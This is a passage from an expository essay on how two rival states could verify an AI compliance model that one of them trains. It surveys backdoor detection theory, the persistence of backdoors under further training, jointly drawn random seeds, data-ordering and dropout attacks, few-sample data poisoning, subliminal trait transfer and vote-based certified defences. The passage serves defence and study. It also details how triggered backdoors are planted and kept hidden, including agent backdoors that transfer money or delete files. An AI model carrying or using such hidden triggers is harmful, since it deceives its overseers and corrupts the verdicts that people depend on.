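| A Fourier-heavy function | Finds the main patterns by querying the model, then measures their weights on its own labelled records | Wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of records |
| A linear function of n numbers | Extrapolates from two random records | Within δ/20n on most records, for a final error of δ |
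| A polynomial of degree d | Extrapolates from d + 1 random records | Within δ divided by a factor of order (nd²)^d on most records |

Any verdict rule for a record of yes-or-no entries, written as +1 and −1, is a weighted sum of patterns, where each pattern is the product of some of the entries. The rule is **Fourier-heavy** if every weight is either zero or at least τ in size. Examples include rules that depend on only a few entries and shallow decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions. Every sufficiently accurate model of such a rule has nearly the correct weights, so a standard search finds the same list of patterns in all of them. B then estimates the weights from its own data, so the resulting model contains nothing that A chose.

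For trees whose depth is the logarithm of the number of entries, this is faster than the best known way of learning the rule from scratch. But it needs an extremely accurate model. With 1,024 entries and a depth of 10, τ is 1/512, so A's model may be wrong on at most one record in 38 million. By the 3/N rule, B could confirm this only by testing the model on more than 100 million labelled records and finding no errors.

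**Linear functions.** Here the model returns a number, such as an estimate of the operations performed. To check a suspicious record x\*, B draws two random records on a straight line through it. Suppose the model returns 0.70 for a record at distance 8 from x\* and 0.80 for one at distance 10. The output rises by 0.05 per unit of distance, so B estimates 0.30 at x\*. B repeats this with other lines and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers do no harm.

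Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the model had returned 0.71 and 0.79, the result would have been 0.39, an error nine times that in each reading. In many dimensions, nearly all random records are far from x\* and at similar distances from it, so the magnification grows in proportion to n. With 1,000 numbers per record and a tolerance of 0.1, A's model must be accurate to 0.000005. A can still steer the answer within the tolerance, which matters in borderline cases. An improved method prevents A from shifting the result on average if the correct answers contain only harmless noise.

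For polynomials, the same idea works with more points on the line, but the errors grow much faster. For n = 100 and d = 2, the factor (nd²)^d is 160,000 before including the constants in the proof.

### Whether compliance has this structure

Part of the running example fits the polynomial case well. The number of operations a job uses is roughly the number of chips times the hours times the speed of each chip. If the speed is known, the total over all jobs is a polynomial of degree 2. But B can calculate that total in a spreadsheet, so it doesn't need A's model for this.

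B needs a model for harder questions, such as whether a hundred small jobs are one large training run split up to hide it, or whether a written explanation for a power surge is plausible. Nobody has shown that the answers to these questions are close to a simple polynomial or a Fourier-heavy function. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also prove that some structure is necessary. If the correct answers follow no pattern, B could do equally well without A's model, using about as many labelled examples as the total number of examples and queries it would have used with the model.

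The results also assume that ordinary records are spread evenly over all possible ones. But in real logs, load, temperature and electricity use rise and fall together. A record drawn at random from all possible ones might show every chip at full load and no electricity use. B would be relying on the model's answers to such impossible records, and a good score on real logs doesn't show that those answers are correct.

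Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave the search for broader classes of problems to future work. In the meantime, treaty negotiators could define compliance as far as possible by arithmetic that both sides can do themselves, so that less depends on a verifier model.

### Catching a trigger when it arrives

B could instead examine each record as it comes in and ask whether it is activating a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, at the Alignment Research Center, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

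1. The attacker chooses a clean model f from an agreed class of models, and also chooses the distribution of ordinary records.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects one record, x\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model f\* in the same class. It must give the opposite verdict on x\* but agree with f on all but a fraction ε of ordinary records.
4. The defender receives either f and a random record, or f\* and x\*, each with probability one half, and must say which.

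The defender's chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of records to which models in the class can assign every possible combination of verdicts. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can divide some sets of three points in all eight ways, but cannot divide any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and cannot otherwise.

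The defender labels a sample of random records with the suspect model, trains a fresh model on those labels, and compares the two models' outputs on the incoming record. If the backdoor changes the output on a fraction ε of records, the sample has about 1/(5ε) records, few enough that it will probably contain none of those changed. The fresh model then learns only the normal behaviour, so a different output on the incoming record suggests a trigger. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a vote. From the proof sketch, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15 · VC · ε, where VC is the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one record in a million, this bound is 1.5 per cent.

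A rarer backdoor is easier to catch this way, because B can train the fresh model on more records without the model picking up the backdoor. The opposite is true when B tests a model on random records.

However, the general method takes exponential time. It can be made efficient when models of the class can be learned efficiently from examples. For the class of all circuits of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In their proof, the clean circuit's outputs look random but are computed from a secret key, and the attacker changes the output for one input and obfuscates the resulting circuit. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient check of this kind can work for all neural networks.

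B could refuse an obfuscated model, but Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training could plausibly produce a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense, in that people cannot work out how it reaches its answers. They also point out that a defender with the original key could easily catch the trigger in their construction. This gives B a reason to ask A for the model and an account of how A built it.

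Decision trees have a very fast defence if all combinations of yes-or-no entries are equally likely. The defender counts the questions between the top of the tree and the record's endpoint, and rejects the record if there are too many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random record has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching an endpoint 20 or more questions deep, because each such endpoint receives at most one record in 2²⁰.

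Now suppose a backdoor changes the verdict on fewer than one record in 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. If x\* took *a* questions in the clean tree and *b* in the backdoored one, then at least one record in 2^(a+b) follows the same two paths as x\*, and the backdoor changes the verdict on every such record. So a + b must be more than 40. Since *a* is almost certainly below 20, *b* must be above 20, and the defender catches the trigger. This defence uses how the tree reaches its verdict and needs no second model. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar methods for other kinds of model, but have few examples so far.

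### Why the trigger is random

Without a random trigger, the defender could be unable to win. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a class of models that each give an unusual verdict on exactly one record. If the attacker could choose both models after seeing x\*, it could choose a "clean" model whose exception is x\* and make the "backdoored" one by moving the exception to another random record. In both cases the defender would see a model with one random exception and an unrelated record, so it could only guess.

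This assumption does not fit a hostile state well, because A writes its own records and can choose the trigger. A record with a valid signature is not a random draw from ordinary records. The assumption is more realistic if the evidence comes from instruments that A cannot influence. A would then have to deliver the verifier before knowing exactly what those instruments would record, whereas the attacker in the game sees x\* before building the backdoor.

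Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the reverse assumption. Their attacker may choose the record but not the correct answers or the distribution of ordinary records. This is closer to B's situation, at least if B collects its own labelled data. However, their methods work only when the correct answers have the right structure.

### Training the model further

B could also train the delivered model on its own clean records to try to overwrite any backdoor. A backdoor that survives this training is called persistent. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that A can make any neural network completely resistant to training by gradient descent, the step-by-step correction described in the first section.

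Their construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final layer that takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The output therefore stays the same, so the gradient is zero for every weight and every measure of error. The correction becomes

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · 0 = w(t),

and the model never changes, however long B trains it.

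This would be hard to hide from B. The file would be about three times as large as necessary and contain three identical blocks. Even if B overlooked them, a single training step that changed no weights would be a clear warning, since training an ordinary network on new data almost always changes some. B could then remove two of the copies and train the third.

The signature backdoor can survive further training less conspicuously. Its verification circuit rejects every record B can produce, so it adds nothing to the output and, in most natural designs, its weights get a gradient of zero. The rest of the model trains normally. B might notice a group of weights that never change, but networks without a backdoor can also contain inactive units.

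The Fourier backdoor survives if B retrains only the output weights wᵢ, because its trigger does not depend on them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor can survive when training also changes the random vectors.

### Evidence from language models

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into language models and then gave the models standard safety training. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor that made a model write insecure code survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration the behaviour became slightly more common, possibly by chance.

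In later studies, how well further training removes a backdoor depends heavily on the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that training on clean data removed a simple backdoor entirely from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and almost entirely from another with 1 billion. Backdoors with triggers optimised for persistence survived the same training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in older chat models, one round of renewed safety training nearly disabled backdoors with short triggers, but those with longer triggers still worked after several rounds.

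Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more elaborate method on an 8-billion-parameter model that could use tools such as email and banking. Hidden triggers, including place names, languages and ranges of internet addresses, made the model take harmful actions such as transferring money or deleting files. The defender knew neither the trigger nor the harmful action. It planted a second backdoor, then trained the model to behave normally when the defender's trigger appeared, hoping this would also remove the unknown backdoor.

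In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. After the second step, the original trigger worked less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. If B thought there was a 50 per cent chance that A had planted a backdoor, and A's backdoor resembled these, the treatment would leave about a 6 per cent chance of a backdoor that still worked at least 5 per cent of the time. When several backdoors were planted together, the first step erased only about 36 per cent of them.

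Sometimes the first step redirected the original trigger to the defender's own backdoor. This would be a particular problem in a verifier with only two verdicts, because the redirected trigger might still produce the verdict A wants. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the intermediate layers of one treated model, although its behaviour had returned to normal.

The attackers in this study did not design their backdoors to survive the treatment. But A could try the treatment on its own copy before delivery, just as it could run a published scanner, and keep only a backdoor that survived. B has another reason for caution. Eggen and colleagues report that, in image classifiers, removing little-used units, limiting large weights and adding noise to the weights could not neutralise their backdoor without making the model unusable.

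B would also have trouble knowing whether further training had removed a backdoor, because B does not know A's trigger. The researchers could test their own triggers before and after the training.

Further training also creates a problem for A, because B could plant a backdoor of its own while changing the weights. A would then have as much reason to distrust the cleaned model as B had to distrust the original. If both states are to rely on the result, they need a way to train it together, starting with random numbers that neither can choose.

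## Drawing the randomness of a training run jointly

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three sources of random numbers that the trainer has not doctored. The receiving state (B) can supply them, the trainer (A) can "somehow" prove that it drew them correctly, or several parties, at least one of them honest, can flip coins together. If B supplies the numbers, it can plant its own backdoor, which A cannot detect. A proof from A can show that the numbers came from a certain program, but not that A kept the first result instead of running the program again. Joint coin-flipping avoids both problems, and neither state has to trust the other.

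*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) shows how a divorced couple in different cities can toss a coin to decide who gets the car. In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number x and sends Bob f(x), where f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bob guesses whether x is even or odd. Alice then sends x so that Bob can check the result. Bob has to guess blindly because he can learn nothing useful about x from f(x), and Alice cannot change x afterwards because no other number gives the same value.

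In cryptography, a commitment is a message that fixes a value without revealing it. Two states could make commitments with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same fingerprint, or to recover a long random string from its fingerprint.

### The protocol step by step

1. A and B agree on the code, the architecture, the training data and a generator, which is a program that expands a short seed into as many random-looking numbers as the run needs. They publish a hash of each file, so that neither can change one unnoticed.
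2. A draws a secret string r_A of 256 random bits and publishes the hash of the letter "A" followed by r_A. B does the same with the letter "B" and its own string r_B.
3. Once both hashes are public, the states reveal their strings, and each checks the other's string against its hash.
4. Both compute the seed s = r_A ⊕ r_B. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 0 wherever two bits are equal and 1 wherever they differ.
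5. The generator expands s into every random number used in training.

With 8 bits instead of 256, A's string might be 10110010 and B's 01101100, which gives the seed 11011110.

Without the letters in step 2, B could publish a copy of A's hash, wait for A to reveal r_A, and then reveal the same string. Any string XORed with itself is all zeros, so B would have chosen the seed.

One honest state is enough to make the seed random. Suppose B draws r_B fairly and A wants a particular seed t. For any r_A, exactly one value of r_B produces t, so

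Pr[s = t] = Pr[r_B = t ⊕ r_A] = 2⁻²⁵⁶.

This holds however A chose r_A, as long as A committed to it before learning anything about r_B. The same argument applies if B is the dishonest party. The commitments have to stay secure only until the reveal, perhaps for an hour, so a break of SHA-256 ten years later would not make the seed unfair.

### Which backdoors this closes

A plants the backdoor in the Fourier construction, the random ReLU network and the frozen first layer by choosing a key and then drawing random numbers to fit it. With a joint draw, the numbers come first, and A would have to find a key that fits them. For any particular key A had in mind before the draw, the chance that all 1,000 products in a 1,000-feature Fourier model land within 0.01 of a half-integer is about 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹.

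A joint draw still leaves weaknesses in the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* notes that even an honestly drawn frozen layer has blind spots. After a joint draw, however, neither state starts out knowing one.

A could still build a signature check into the architecture, poison the data or edit the finished weights, since none of these depends on the random numbers. If the treaty allows A to add noise to the finished weights, the states should draw that noise from the joint seed too, which would block the sparse PCA backdoor in pre-trained classifiers. B also needs a separate check to confirm that A used the seed.

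Machine learning software mostly uses fast random number generators such as the Mersenne Twister and Philox, which are not built for security. A cryptographic generator is better, because no efficient test can distinguish its output from true randomness. But that guarantee holds only if the seed is secret, and here both states know it. They would have to assume, as cryptographers often do, that the output has no structure A could exploit even knowing the seed.

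For a small set of random numbers, the two states can avoid this assumption by drawing every bit jointly. A frozen layer with 256 × 25,600 weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes up about 26 megabytes. Each state could commit to a random file of that size, and a published formula would turn the XOR of the two files into numbers that follow a bell curve.

### Why the seed has to come last

Both states must publish the hashes of the code, architecture and data before either reveals its random string. Otherwise state A could adapt the design to numbers it already knows.

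Suppose the first layer combines two meter readings as 0.5x − 1.5y. Raising both readings by 1 changes the result by −1. If A can still choose the units after seeing these weights, it can enter x in units a third as large, which triples its value. In terms of the original readings, the layer then computes 1.5x − 1.5y, so raising both by 1 changes nothing. The model now has a blind spot even though the random numbers were fair. B might notice the odd units, but developers routinely rescale their inputs, so A would have an excuse.

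A could also fit the data to the seed. It could secretly train on many slightly different data sets and submit only the one whose model made the mistakes most useful to A.

### What a state gains by refusing to reveal

The weak point of the protocol is step 3. If B reveals first, A can compute the seed before revealing its own string. If A dislikes the seed, it can claim a technical fault and ask to start again. Blum foresaw this and relied on a judge who could make a party complete the protocol, but rival states have no such judge.

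No cleverer protocol solves the problem completely. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any two-party protocol, one party can bias the coin by stopping early. The bias is the distance between the probability of heads and one half. Moran, Naor and Segev, in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, give the limit for a protocol with r rounds of messages as

bias ≥ 1 / (8r + 2).

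With 100 rounds, the bias is at least 1/802, or about 0.12 percentage points. Reducing it to 2⁻⁴⁰ would take about 137 billion rounds.

In Cleve's argument, each party needs a fallback bit at every step in case the other stops responding. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so if both are fair they agree half the time. By the end they always agree. Their agreement must therefore increase at some step, where one party has information about the result that the other's fallback bit does not yet reflect. A party that quits there when it dislikes the likely result can bias the outcome. This takes no special computing power, because the party only has to follow the protocol honestly and decide when to quit. Moran and colleagues later built a protocol whose bias is only about twice Cleve's minimum.

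The theorem applies when the honest party must produce a coin even if the other one quits. B has another option, which is to refuse to go ahead without a completed draw. A can then force restarts but cannot influence any single draw. If B allows k restarts, A sees at most k + 1 independent seeds and can keep whichever it likes, provided that it decides on each before seeing the next. The chance that at least one of them has a property of probability p is

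1 − (1 − p)^(k+1), which is at most (k + 1)p.

| Restarts allowed | Seeds A can choose among | Chance of a one-in-1,000 property | Chance of a property of probability 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 3 | 4 | 0.4% | 1 in 270 billion |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1% | 1 in 100 billion |
| 100 | 101 | 9.6% | 1 in 11 billion |

A would need about 760 billion restarts for an even chance of getting a property that occurs with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. At one restart a day, that would take two billion years. The backdoors described above need properties that are far rarer.

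If A chose the seed alone, it could search through seeds in private, and a state could easily make 2⁴⁰ attempts if each one were quick. With a joint draw, B sees every attempt. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls this kind of search "grinding" and assumes a system that limits the number of retries and allows it to be audited. The treaty could likewise allow, say, three restarts and require a record of who caused each one.

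Restarts could still help A get a property that is common among models trained from different seeds. Such models make somewhat different mistakes, and with 11 seeds A might find one whose model was unusually lenient towards records like A's own. But A would have to train a model from each seed to find out. If A must reveal within ten minutes and training takes weeks, it can examine only the starting numbers. If a computer fails during training, A should repeat the run with the same seed. Otherwise A could claim a crash to reject a finished model and get a new seed.

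A neutral third state could remove even this small advantage. According to Moran and colleagues, completely fair protocols exist when a majority of the parties are honest. Beimel, Omri and Orlov explain in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that Cleve's limit applies once half or more of the parties may be malicious. A could give one share of r_A to B and another to the neutral state, so that together they could reconstruct the string if A refused to reveal it. B would do the same with r_B. If the neutral state secretly sided with A, it could withhold its share, and B would again have to count restarts.

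### Public beacons and innocent-looking constants

The states could instead take the seed from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes fresh random bits at fixed times. NIST has run one that publishes 512 bits every minute. A beacon is convenient, but its users have to trust its operator. If A's government runs it, B is no better off than if A picks the seed.

Adding a beacon's output to the two secret strings is safer, but the order of the steps matters. If the beacon publishes its bits after both states have revealed their strings, neither state gains anything by refusing to reveal, because neither knows the seed yet. However, the operator then knows r_A and r_B before it publishes, and under XOR it can choose bits that produce any seed it wants. If the beacon publishes before the reveal, the operator cannot steer the result without knowing r_B, but A can again force a restart by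 refusing to reveal. B should prefer this order, since a few restarts give A very little, while an operator that publishes last can choose the seed.

Cryptographers have also traditionally used constants that look above suspicion, such as the digits of π. Nobody could have tampered with π, but everyone knows it in advance, so A could fit the data and design to it. A might also have more choice than it appears to have. With 20 famous constants, 10 hash functions, 10 ways of writing a number and 50 starting positions, A could choose among 100,000 seeds and defend each as the natural one. Ten restarts give it only 11, and B would not see A's search through the seeds.

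Unexplained constants can hide a backdoor, as they may have in Dual EC DRBG, the suspect American generator mentioned earlier. Its constants were two points on an elliptic curve, and the standard did not show how they were chosen. Whoever chose them may have known a number relating the two points, which would let them work out the generator's internal state from a short stretch of its output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

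The states should therefore choose a generator whose constants all have a public explanation. B should also avoid drawing r_B with equipment or software that A may have influenced. If A could predict r_B, it could commit to r_A = t ⊕ r_B and get any seed t it wanted, and every check in the protocol would still succeed. Blum's protocol assumes that each party has its own source of true randomness. B needs very little randomness, since 100 rolls of an ordinary die contain slightly more than 256 bits.

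Statistical tests of random numbers are a poor substitute for knowing where the numbers came from. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes a doctored generator that passed NIST's official randomness tests at their default settings but still undermined randomized smoothing. If B uses smoothing as a defence, it should generate the noise itself.

### Every random choice in training

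A training run uses random numbers at many points, and drawing the starting weights fairly does not make the other draws fair. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) lists these points and what an attacker could gain at each. The table adapts part of that list and adds a row for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

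| Random choice | What it decides | What A could gain by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Where training begins | A hidden backdoor in layers that stay random, or a weaker model |
| Data splitting | Which records A trains on and which it keeps for testing | Missing or unbalanced kinds of record |
| Data order | Which records each training step uses | Lower accuracy, or a backdoor made from genuine records |
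| Data augmentation | How the program varies each training example | Wrong answers on chosen inputs, with normal overall accuracy |
| Dropout | Which units the program switches off at each step | Errors concentrated in one verdict |
| Sampling in reinforcement learning | Which answers the model tries | A say in which behaviour training strengthens |

An attacker can plant a backdoor just by choosing the order of the training data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) left every training example and label unchanged. Regrouping examples across batches by how difficult they were for a second model cut the accuracy of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 from 90.5 per cent to between 26 and 31 per cent. Changing only the order of whole batches cut it to between 78 and 80 per cent, and had almost no effect on a model that classified news stories.

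B would notice losses like these, but Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors this way. They filled part of each batch with genuine, correctly labelled images chosen so that their combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned images. The trigger then worked 91 per cent of the time on average when the attacker could see the model during training, and 68 per cent when the attacker could not, though both figures varied widely. With openly poisoned data, it worked 99 per cent of the time.

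An attacker with less control does less damage. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker chose only which examples came at the start of training. Accuracy fell modestly, and the model kept learning.

An attacker can also exploit dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) chose which units to drop while keeping to the prescribed proportion. In an image classifier with 100 categories, the share of images assigned to the target category that belonged there fell from 81.7 to 47.1 per cent, with no loss of overall accuracy. A similar attack on a verifier could make it classify too many cases as compliant. Yuan and colleagues point out that such an attack is hard to prove to a third party, since honest dropout could have chosen the same units by chance. With a joint seed,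 an attacker could not use this defence, because the seed determines exactly which units the program should drop.

Starting weights can do harm even when training later changes them. In *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, Grosse and colleagues (2019) lowered accuracy and slowed training by rearranging the starting weights without altering their overall statistics.

Researchers have studied this less in reinforcement learning. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* warns that someone who chooses the random draws behind a model's output can hide a message in that output while the probability of each step looks normal. During training, the same freedom would let A choose which of the model's possible answers had a chance to earn a reward.

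The states therefore need to find every place where the code uses a random number. Prabhu and colleagues found that popular machine learning frameworks differ widely in how they set seeds, and that some use a fixed string or the system clock. Their tool, RNGGuard, scans a library's source code for random functions and replaces insecure ones when the program runs. The states could adapt such a tool to make every random function draw on the joint seed. They could also derive a separate seed for each purpose by hashing the joint seed with a label such as "data order", so that an extra draw in one part of the program wouldn't change the numbers in another.

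A fair shuffle does not protect B if the data contain poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the attack was most successful when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning, which is roughly how a fair shuffle distributes them. Poisoned examples at the beginning were mostly ineffective because the later clean training removed the backdoor. Those at the end worked about as well as evenly spread ones if there were enough of them, for instance 100.

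## Agreeing on the data and the design

Even with a fair seed and an honest run, A can plant a backdoor if it decides what goes into the run. Goldwasser and colleagues left open this harder case, in which the trainer supplies expertise as well as computing power. A would then normally choose the training records, the network's layout and the software, and an honest run would reproduce whatever A had hidden in them.

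### How few poisoned documents are enough

In data poisoning, an attacker plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data, while the training itself is carried out honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that such backdoors would usually fail their strict test of undetectability, because earlier work had found statistical traces of poisoned examples. B would still have to find those traces, and the poisoned examples can be a tiny part of the data.

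In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest experiment on poisoning training data at the time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough.

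For the largest model, 250 poisoned documents were enough, or 0.00016 per cent of its training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would have meant about 155,000 documents of this length. The team found the same pattern when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter chat model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference.

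Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, but a verifier's backdoor might be simple too, since it only has to produce one of two verdicts the model already gives. The team did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that switched the model's language. B should still assume that a few hundred bad records could be enough, and that adding more good ones may not help.

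### Data that looks harmless

Harmful data may contain none of the strange phrases or false labels that an auditor would look for. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that favoured owls write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, came to favour owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. The effect occurred only when both models shared a base model. The work appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits tested were simple.

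This could matter to B because data-centre logs consist largely of numbers. If A used a model to generate practice logs, they could pass on a bias even if every log was plausible and correctly labelled.

This channel is unreliable, however. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in models anyone can download, the effect depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. B could therefore insist that training adjust all the weights. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

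Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depended on context. One model mentioned wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when given the opening instruction used in training, but in only 13 per cent without it. The original rate was 9 per cent. The effect is fragile, but that should not reassure B, because a bias that appears only in a particular context behaves much like a backdoor.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even make poisoned data take effect. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. A model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

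They explain this with a regression model, which in simplified form has two unknowns. Let *a* be how strongly the model links German with the task of continuing a list, and *b* how strongly it links German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the poisoned data show only that

a + b = 1.

Training tends to favour solutions with small weights, which here puts most of the effect on the task. The test questions involve no lists, so no German appears. The clean examples contain the task without the name or any sign of the trait, so a = 0 and b = 1.

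The effect does not require a teacher model or LoRA. Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits that had a white patch and a false label. Adding 9,000 clean digits raised the patch's success rate on other digits from 10 to 60 per cent.

Suppose all of A's poisoned logs come from sites with one make of cooling system. B trains a test model on A's logs alone and finds nothing wrong. B then adds its own clean logs from other sites, and from the contrast the verifier learns to treat that make as a sign of compliance. B should therefore test the full mixture and compare models trained with and without A's logs. It could also remove any feature that appears only in A's logs. In the German experiment, removing the name from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect. Clarke and colleagues warn that safety methods that audit or filter training data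 in isolation could miss this kind of poison.

### Letting a thousand models vote

One defence limits the damage without requiring B to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the data among many models:

1. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of, say, 1,000 groups, using only the content of that example.
2. A separate model learns from each group.
3. All 1,000 models judge every record, and the most common verdict wins.

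Suppose 700 models vote "violation" and 300 vote "compliant". Adding or removing one training example changes one group, and so at most one vote. If poisoning moves r votes, "violation" still wins as long as

700 − r > 300 + r, or r < 200.

So 199 added examples cannot change this verdict, whatever they contain, and 200 could at most produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, possibly in a different group, so the guarantee covers only about 100 alterations. The limit on added examples is half the margin of the vote, so it cannot exceed half the number of models.

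B can calculate this certificate for each record from the votes alone, even if the data already contain poison. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also covers records with triggers. But it guarantees only that the verdict is the one the models would have reached without the poison, and that verdict could still be wrong.

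The certificate is useless if A supplied half the data. If 100,000 records are split into 1,000 groups, each group has about 50 of A's records, so A could influence every vote. Even a unanimous vote is safe against only about 500 poisoned records, far fewer than the 50,000 A supplied.

The states could instead keep each supplier's records in separate groups. Let f be the share of models trained on A's data, and assume that all of them vote for the wrong verdict. If a share q of the other models is right, the correct verdict wins when

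q(1 − f) > ½, or q > 1 / (2(1 − f)).

If A supplied half the data, q, the share of the other models that are right, would have to exceed 100 per cent, which is impossible. If A supplied a third, q would have to exceed 75 per cent, and if it supplied a tenth, about 56 per cent. Voting therefore helps most when neutral parties supply much of the data.

### What the vote costs in accuracy

Each model sees only a small part of the data, so it learns less. Levine and Feizi measured the resulting loss of accuracy on two standard sets of images. The last column shows how many poisoned examples the vote could withstand and still classify at least half of the test images correctly.

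| Task | Models | Accuracy | Poisoned examples withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10, if only labels can be false | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 false labels |

When 1,000 models were trained on CIFAR-10, each model learned from about 50 photographs and was right only 23 per cent of the time. The loss is worse on harder tasks. On small photographs in 1,000 categories, Wang and Feizi got 52.5 per cent accuracy from a single model and 18.3 per cent from 16 models voting. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) let the groups overlap in a structured way, but this raised the share of images with a given certificate by less than 5 percentage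 points.

The table's last row is more encouraging. In that version, every model learns general features from all the photographs but is trained on labels only for its own group. If neutral instruments recorded the data and the states disagree only about which records count as violations, B could get this protection with little loss of accuracy. The certificate would not cover tampering with the records themselves, because that could affect all 1,000 models.

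Voting can also help beyond the certified limit. In one of Wang and Feizi's tests, the certificate could cover at most 8 poisoned photographs. With 32 among 1.28 million, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time against a single model and 23 per cent against a vote of 16 models. With 384, it succeeded about 97 per cent of the time even against the vote.

### The starting model

Language models need far more text than one group could provide, so the models in a vote usually start from one that somebody has already trained. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 examples each to choose the right software tool for a request. The vote was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the original model. For the median request, an attacker would have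 had to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the vote's choice. A decision took 150 seconds on one chip instead of 0.3, but the delay would hardly matter for a treaty verdict.

This certificate covers only the 50,000 fine-tuning examples. If A had made the starting model and hidden a backdoor in it, all 500 copies would start with that backdoor. Fine-tuning might not remove it, since signature backdoors and some others survive further training. The copies could then vote unanimously for A's verdict, which would give the certificate its maximum strength.

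B has the same problem with a single model. It could check every fine-tuning record, draw the seed jointly with A and verify the training run, and still receive any backdoor A had put into the starting model.

Training from scratch avoids this. It would also block the channel that Cloud and colleagues found, if the states fixed the data before drawing the starting weights. A could not have used a teacher that shared those weights to make practice logs, because the weights would not yet have existed.

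### Backdoors in the layout

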